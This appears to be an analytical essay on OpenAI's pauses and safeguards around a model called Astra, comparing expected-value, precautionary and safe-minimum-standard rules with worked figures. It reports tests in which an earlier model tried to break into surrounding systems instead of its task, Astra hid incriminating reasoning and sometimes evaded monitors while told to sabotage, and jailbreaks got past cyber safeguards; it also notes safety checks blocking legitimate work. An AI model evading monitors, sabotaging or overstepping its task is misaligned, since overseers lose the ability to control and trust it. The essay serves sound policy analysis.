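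When the possible loss is $20 trillion and the delay costs $400 billion, the expected-value rule is stricter than the safe minimum standard. The delay's expected benefit exceeds its cost by $200 billion, so the expected-value rule favors the delay, but the safe minimum standard allows an exception because the sacrifice is intolerable. Bishop's exception depends on how much society can bear to give up, so a larger possible loss does not automatically make the exception harder to justify. A committee applying the standard would have good reason to consider both rules before granting an exception this costly.

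OpenAI also had the option of pausing only the less secure activities, rather than stopping all work on Astra or carrying on as before. Suppose a full halt would cost $2 billion and remove the whole risk, while a partial pause would cost $0.5 billion and remove 80 percent of it. If the risk is p, the net benefit in billions of dollars is 200p − 2 for the full halt and 160p − 0.5 for the partial pause. To maximize expected value, the company should carry on if the risk is below about 0.3 percent, choose the partial pause if it is between that and 3.75 percent, and stop all work if it is higher.

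The strong precautionary rule would allow a partial pause only if the developer had shown that the remaining activities were safe. Under the safe minimum standard, a partial pause would be preferable because it is cheaper, as long as the remaining work could not plausibly lead to an irreversible loss.

### What the delays cost

The real costs are hard to include in such a calculation. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar amount. Even a rough figure would help, because with a possible loss of $200 billion, every extra $2 billion of cost raises the break-even reduction in risk by 1 percentage point.

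The most precise figure is OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring system, which checks models' reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. The company estimated that the system uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference (the running of models) that it monitors, though the share varies considerably between tasks. If monitored work made up a quarter of OpenAI's inference, the overhead would be 5 percent of its total inference. The company says it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but the expected-value rule would count the cost regardless of who pays it.

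The safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits on Astra's cyber abilities also prevent agencies and businesses from making some repairs to their own systems.

This last drawback may grow with time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. If the window were six months long, a four-week delay would take up about 15 percent of it. This is a good reason to give trusted defenders early access, as OpenAI did, but a weaker reason for a general release, which also gives attackers a chance to get around the safeguards.

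*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described its pause as having a competitive cost. However, sales lost to a rival count for little under Bishop's exception. Both pauses lasted two weeks or less, and nothing OpenAI has reported suggests that they brought society close to an intolerable sacrifice.

### How OpenAI's conduct compares with the rules

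Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on the meaning of "specified". On August 7, the company listed stricter controls and allowed work that met them to continue. If that list counts as a Critical standard, the framework no longer required a halt. If the standard had to be complete first, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra, because it was still defining security requirements over the following weeks. One could also argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal designation on September 1, when OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Using the precautionary clause's "cannot rule out" wording for the duty to halt would have removed this last ambiguity.

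Under the framework, OpenAI was also expected to update it before any model became Critical. The company was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and two weeks later it designated Astra under the existing rules. The people judging Astra therefore had to set the standard when the model already depended on it. That makes a threshold less useful, since a main reason to write an if-then commitment is to choose the response before a valuable model depends on it.

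OpenAI's targeted pauses and restricted access resemble what an expected-value planner might choose. But its August and September posts on Astra include no estimate of the probability of severe harm or the benefits of release. So outsiders cannot tell whether the company was below the break-even point, or whether the benefits of another month of work would have outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI's response in August was precautionary in that it tightened security before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous, and held back the largest training run while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. The September release would have been harder to justify under a strong precautionary rule. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but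 if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting past this layer at least once. Other safeguards would then have to stop the attacker.

Tests for misaligned behaviour were more encouraging. One simulation tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of tests and Astra never did, though a result of zero does not rule out a small risk.

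OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. A regulator who wanted proof of safety might reasonably have asked for better monitoring before the release, while an expected-value planner could have accepted the weakness if the benefits were large enough.

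OpenAI's choice of safeguards fits the safe minimum standard fairly well. The company offered Astra through its own servers, so it could still withdraw the model, and it strengthened the protection of the weights, whose theft it could not have reversed. But it did not publish an explanation of which losses would be irreversible or how close Astra might be to causing them. The standard allows an exception when caution becomes too expensive, but it would have required someone outside the company to judge that claim. OpenAI made no such claim, so the case did not test the exception.

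After the September incident, OpenAI made the end of its pause conditional on confirming that the gap in its restrictions was closed and on further testing. This condition has no cost limit and is close to the strong precautionary rule, except that the company judged the evidence itself. An expected-value planner might also have paused. If it had estimated the risk that a pause could remove at 0.5 percent before the incident and 2 percent afterward, the estimate would have crossed the 1 percent break-even point.

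The outcome so far cannot show which rule was best. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of a catastrophe from releasing Astra at 5 percent and another at 0.1 percent. The first would have put the chance of no catastrophe at 95 percent and the second at 99.9 percent, so the absence of one gives little reason to prefer either estimate. We also can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released Astra a month earlier or a year later. The case also comes from a single company. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Because much cyber damage is repairable and the pauses were short, the decisions about Astra reveal little about how a company would handle a model that could help create a pandemic, or a delay that lasted for years.

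### What the safety-case guidelines change

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

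The guidelines change the trigger most. Under the Preparedness Framework, people first had to decide whether Astra was Critical, which took almost four weeks from the first warning. The guidelines instead require a safety argument for every frontier run of this kind, whatever threshold the model has reached. This moves the burden of proof to the people who want to train the model, as the precautionary rule recommends.

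They also change who can stop a run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI must begin pausing every run that depends on that case.

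Letting any one reviewer veto a run favours caution. If three reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time, whereas a majority will notice it only half the time. A single veto also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe run, a single veto stops 27 percent of safe runs, compared with about 3 percent under majority rule. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting when a mistaken veto causes a short delay and a missed flaw causes an irreversible loss. But reviewers who rely on the same evidence will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller.

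The guidelines do not specify how safe a model must be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe", so someone has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can judge the argument. An expected-value planner would compare the remaining risk with the benefits, a precautionary regulator would set a limit on that risk, and an official applying the safe minimum standard would ask whether the safeguards prevent irreversible losses at a bearable cost. The same safety case for Astra could pass one of these tests and fail another.

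All the reviewers with a veto also work for OpenAI. The guidelines give the board's safety committee access to the documents and require auditors to have enough access to check them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a further step the company took in November, when Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could supply the independent evidence that all three clauses require. To turn the guidelines into the safe minimum standard, OpenAI would also have to name the irreversible losses that a safety case must address and give up the power to decide for itself when preventing them costs too much.
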